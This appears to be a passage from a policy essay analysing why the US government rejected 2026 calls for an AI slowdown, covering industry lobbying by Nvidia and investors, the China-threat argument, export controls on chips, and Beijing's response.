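President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution. He had been just as reluctant to cooperate with China, he said, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" The leading state in the realist example reasons almost exactly this way when it refuses a cap that would narrow its lead. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts his position even with Xi Jinping's.

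A simple industry-veto theory does not easily explain this refusal, because two of the country's leading developers had asked for limits. In the earlier worked example's terms, the American government's ceiling seems to have been lower than theirs. The government also neglected the federal centre that tests AI models, which OpenAI wanted it to strengthen. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A foreign government that wanted to test models jointly with the United States would have a weak partner.

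Altman and Amodei may not have asked for anything that would hurt their companies. A company risks little by requesting a coordinated slowdown that governments are unlikely to arrange. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, and Amodei's essay also called for measures that would hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI did delay the release of its latest model over safety concerns, which presumably hurt its business somewhat. But even if both men acted from self-interest, the government refused limits that its leading developers had asked for, so those developers weren't the obstacle.

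Companies that build AI for defence and security benefit directly from rivalry with China, and may have helped to create it. At an investment event in San Francisco in October, founders and investors said the hands-off policy would increase these companies' profits. One speaker pointed to $13.5 billion in the defence budget for autonomous systems and AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has unusually good access to the president. Trump phoned him in September while Huang was on stage, and told the audience over speakerphone that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress".

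Trump was therefore siding with one part of the industry against another. If Nvidia or the big investors can veto an agreement, support from OpenAI and Anthropic makes no difference. This version of the industry explanation is much harder to reject, although it needs evidence that Trump would have agreed to limits if Nvidia had wanted them. One reason to doubt it is that Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax" in the same phone call. If he doesn't believe in the danger, he would have reason to refuse a treaty even without a rival or industry lobbying. Curi (2026) also reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that people close to the White House and Congress increasingly see AI leaders as a political liability.

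Trump accepted self-regulation instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary 308-word accord that promises internal controls and outside audits. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". Its advantage was that companies on both sides of the argument could sign it.

### The China threat as a lobbying argument

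Critics of the AI industry believe that companies exaggerate the threat from China to escape regulation. Companies do mention this threat. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) quotes Leading the Future's strategists as saying that the country needs a national framework that "wins the race against China". The group's donors could lose a lot from strict rules. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, is an investor in OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public.

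But the group's advertisements are mostly about subjects such as the economy and immigration, not AI. If its consultants thought fear of China would win over voters, they would presumably have used it in the advertisements. The argument seems directed at politicians, many of whom already believed it.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, makes a stronger accusation, that American developers helped to create the rivalry. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as drivers of a policy that promotes American AI while holding China back. In 2017, Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By late 2024 he was writing that democracies needed to stay ahead of autocracies and that Washington should limit access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic again asked for strict controls in a submission to the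 White House in March 2025.

The essay's history of the export controls suggests that the government did not invent the threat to please its industry. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, was already linking advanced computing to national security in the autumn of 2022. The first major controls came that October, a month before the release of ChatGPT and before Anthropic, founded in 2021, had a product on the market. The controls also hurt some of America's most valuable companies. The essay puts the cost to chip and equipment makers, including foreign ones, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

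The essay traces the officials' idea partly to researchers who wanted to prevent anyone from misusing AI and who saw computing power as the easiest thing to restrict. One of them, Jack Clark, co-wrote an influential report in 2018 and later co-founded Anthropic. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, helped turn this general worry into one about China, and several of its former staff worked on the controls inside the Biden administration. One of its main funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. The fear of China therefore came at first from researchers and a think tank as well as officials, and companies looking for profit took it up when it was already influential.

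Industry leaders and groups use competition with China to support contradictory policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Huang has argued that restrictions help China by forcing its companies to develop their own chips. Leading the Future cites China as a reason for light regulation, and Amodei cites it as a reason for the US and Chinese governments to negotiate. Because people use the argument to support such different policies, it can't by itself explain which one is adopted. It may still make a slowdown harder to defend, because each side tells officials that losing to China would be a disaster.

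*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept verification as separate threats to future limits on AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such limits. In his table of how the threats interact, company influence makes refusal worse, but neither refusal nor geopolitical change makes companies more influential. The American evidence suggests adding a link in that direction, because a company has a better chance of avoiding regulation if it can present its product as a weapon against China.

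### Nvidia's campaign to sell to China

Nvidia wanted Washington to treat China less like an enemy when it came to chip sales. It had almost $20 billion of sales to China last year, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, and wants to sell much more. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that the company's lobbying grew from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and intensified after new controls in December 2024. Infobae puts the 2025 figure at $6 million and says Nvidia had already passed that by September 2026. The company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day to officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department issues export licences.

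The policy then moved in Nvidia's direction:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bans exports of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China |
| August 2025 | Licenses some H20 sales |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | Reviews H200 applications case by case |
| February 2026 | Licenses limited H200 shipments |

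This is some of the best available evidence that a company can change security policy towards a rival. But Washington had reasons to make concessions besides pressure from Nvidia. China had retaliated against American controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which American manufacturers need.

Nvidia's $25 million pledge towards Trump's White House ballroom has raised further questions because of its timing. The company made the pledge in October 2025, between the H20 licences and the H200 announcement. Huang told Congress that the White House had asked for the money, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). Nvidia says the gift had nothing to do with its business interests, and lawmakers have not established that it influenced any decision.

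Nvidia persuaded the US government to relax its export controls but gained little from it. Beijing limited what Chinese companies could buy, so H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### How Beijing read the slowdown proposals

Chinese officials and state media treated the calls for a slowdown as another attempt to hold China back. Amodei had made this easy to argue, because in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United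 States also restricted China's access to computing power.

An article in the state-run Global Times (2026) applies something like the industry explanation to the United States. It calls Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk "spokespersons for interests deeply embedded in the US political-capital complex". It cites as evidence Anthropic's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, and its donations to a group that wants tighter chip controls. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, claims in the article that the companies want to protect closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and to use safety rules to keep competitors out.

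Parts of this are plausible, and some people outside the Chinese government agree. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Fortune that Amodei's essay was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". But the Global Times also presents Trump's rejection of the slowdown as part of the same effort to contain China. If both slowing down and refusing to slow down count as containment, no American policy could disprove the theory. The article also serves Chinese commercial interests, because Chinese developers compete with closed American models by giving theirs away.

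We can't tell from these reactions whether Beijing objected to the slowdown or to the chip controls that came with it. Altman's appeal for coordination seems to have caused less anger than Amodei's essay. This suggests that the controls were the bigger problem. Xi also reportedly wanted a serious discussion of frontier model safety. A proposal for a slowdown without new chip controls, or with fewer of the existing ones, would be a better test. Amodei would probably oppose it, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be very dangerous.

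The two governments did agree to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, an idea Amodei had also put to the Security Council, but he probably didn't cause the agreement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met his Chinese counterpart earlier that week, so officials may have been working on the proposal well before the speech.

### Export controls and China's chip makers

American chip controls were meant to slow Chinese AI, but they also gave Chinese chip makers customers they might not otherwise have had. A developer that can't buy Nvidia's best processors has to consider Huawei's. Orders from such developers pay for research and factories, which give the chip makers more to lose if Nvidia returns. The Cairo Review describes Huawei as trying to rebuild the whole Chinese semiconductor supply chain to support advanced AI hardware. By 2025, Chinese companies had over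 40 percent of their home market for AI processors.

Chinese companies' progress gives Washington a reason to tighten the rules. After 2022 it lowered the performance threshold above which a chip needs an export licence, then restricted more machinery and blacklisted companies across the Chinese supply chain. The April 2025 ban on the H20 came three months after DeepSeek's R1 showed how well a Chinese company could do despite the controls. Each new restriction closes off more of the Chinese market to foreign suppliers, which helps the Chinese companies that survive it.

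This cycle could make an agreement harder to reach even if neither government planned it. The export controls have strengthened the Chinese companies that would lose if Washington offered Beijing better chips in return for limits on AI. In the United States, by contrast, the controls turned Nvidia into a powerful lobby against them.

However, the cycle isn't automatic. Washington relaxed the controls on some chips in 2025 although Chinese companies were still improving. Loosening them was also one of Xi's main requests at the September 2026 summit, and in November China warned the United States against imposing new ones, according to CBS News' *China warns against new U.S. export controls on chips* (2026). Xi's request would be odd if chip makers controlled Chinese policy, unless it was mostly about equipment, since Huawei and its suppliers would gain from buying foreign machinery while Beijing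 kept Nvidia's processors out. Whether China asks first for chips or machines in a negotiation would therefore be a useful clue to whose interests it is protecting.

### What the timing can show

China wanted its own chip industry long before the main US export controls of 2022. It set up a large national fund for semiconductors in 2014 and published the "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. But the controls may have created much of the support for self-reliance among Chinese companies. Before 2022, a Chinese AI developer had little reason to choose a weaker domestic processor for the sake of national policy.

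To measure the effect of the controls, researchers could compare chips that Washington restricted with similar ones that it didn't. If Chinese chipmakers' sales rose faster in the restricted types, and only after each new rule, the controls were probably responsible. If those sales were already rising just as fast before the rules, Chinese industrial policy is the better explanation. Stockpiling complicates the comparison. Companies that expect a ban buy extra foreign chips, so Chinese chipmakers' sales may not rise until months after the ban starts.

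Chinese chip makers may have asked Beijing to keep the H200 out, or officials may have decided to do so without being asked, and the chip makers benefited. Dated letters or minutes from the weeks before customs began refusing the chips could show which happened, but none are public.

In the United States, the order of events is clearer for chip controls than for regulation. Officials imposed the controls before Anthropic campaigned for them, and Nvidia's lobbying grew mainly after the controls had hurt its business. On regulation, Trump repealed Biden's main order on AI safety on the first day of his term in January 2025, seven months before investors launched Leading the Future. But Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had endorsed him in July 2024, so industry supporters had his attention before he took office.

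The most useful policy changes to study would be ones that neither country's companies caused, such as an American court striking down a set of export controls on procedural grounds. If Chinese chip makers then lost customers and began lobbying against foreign processors, the controls had been protecting them from competition and had given them a market to defend. If Beijing had already ordered developers to buy domestic chips, and sales hardly changed, the controls mattered less than Washington's critics believe.
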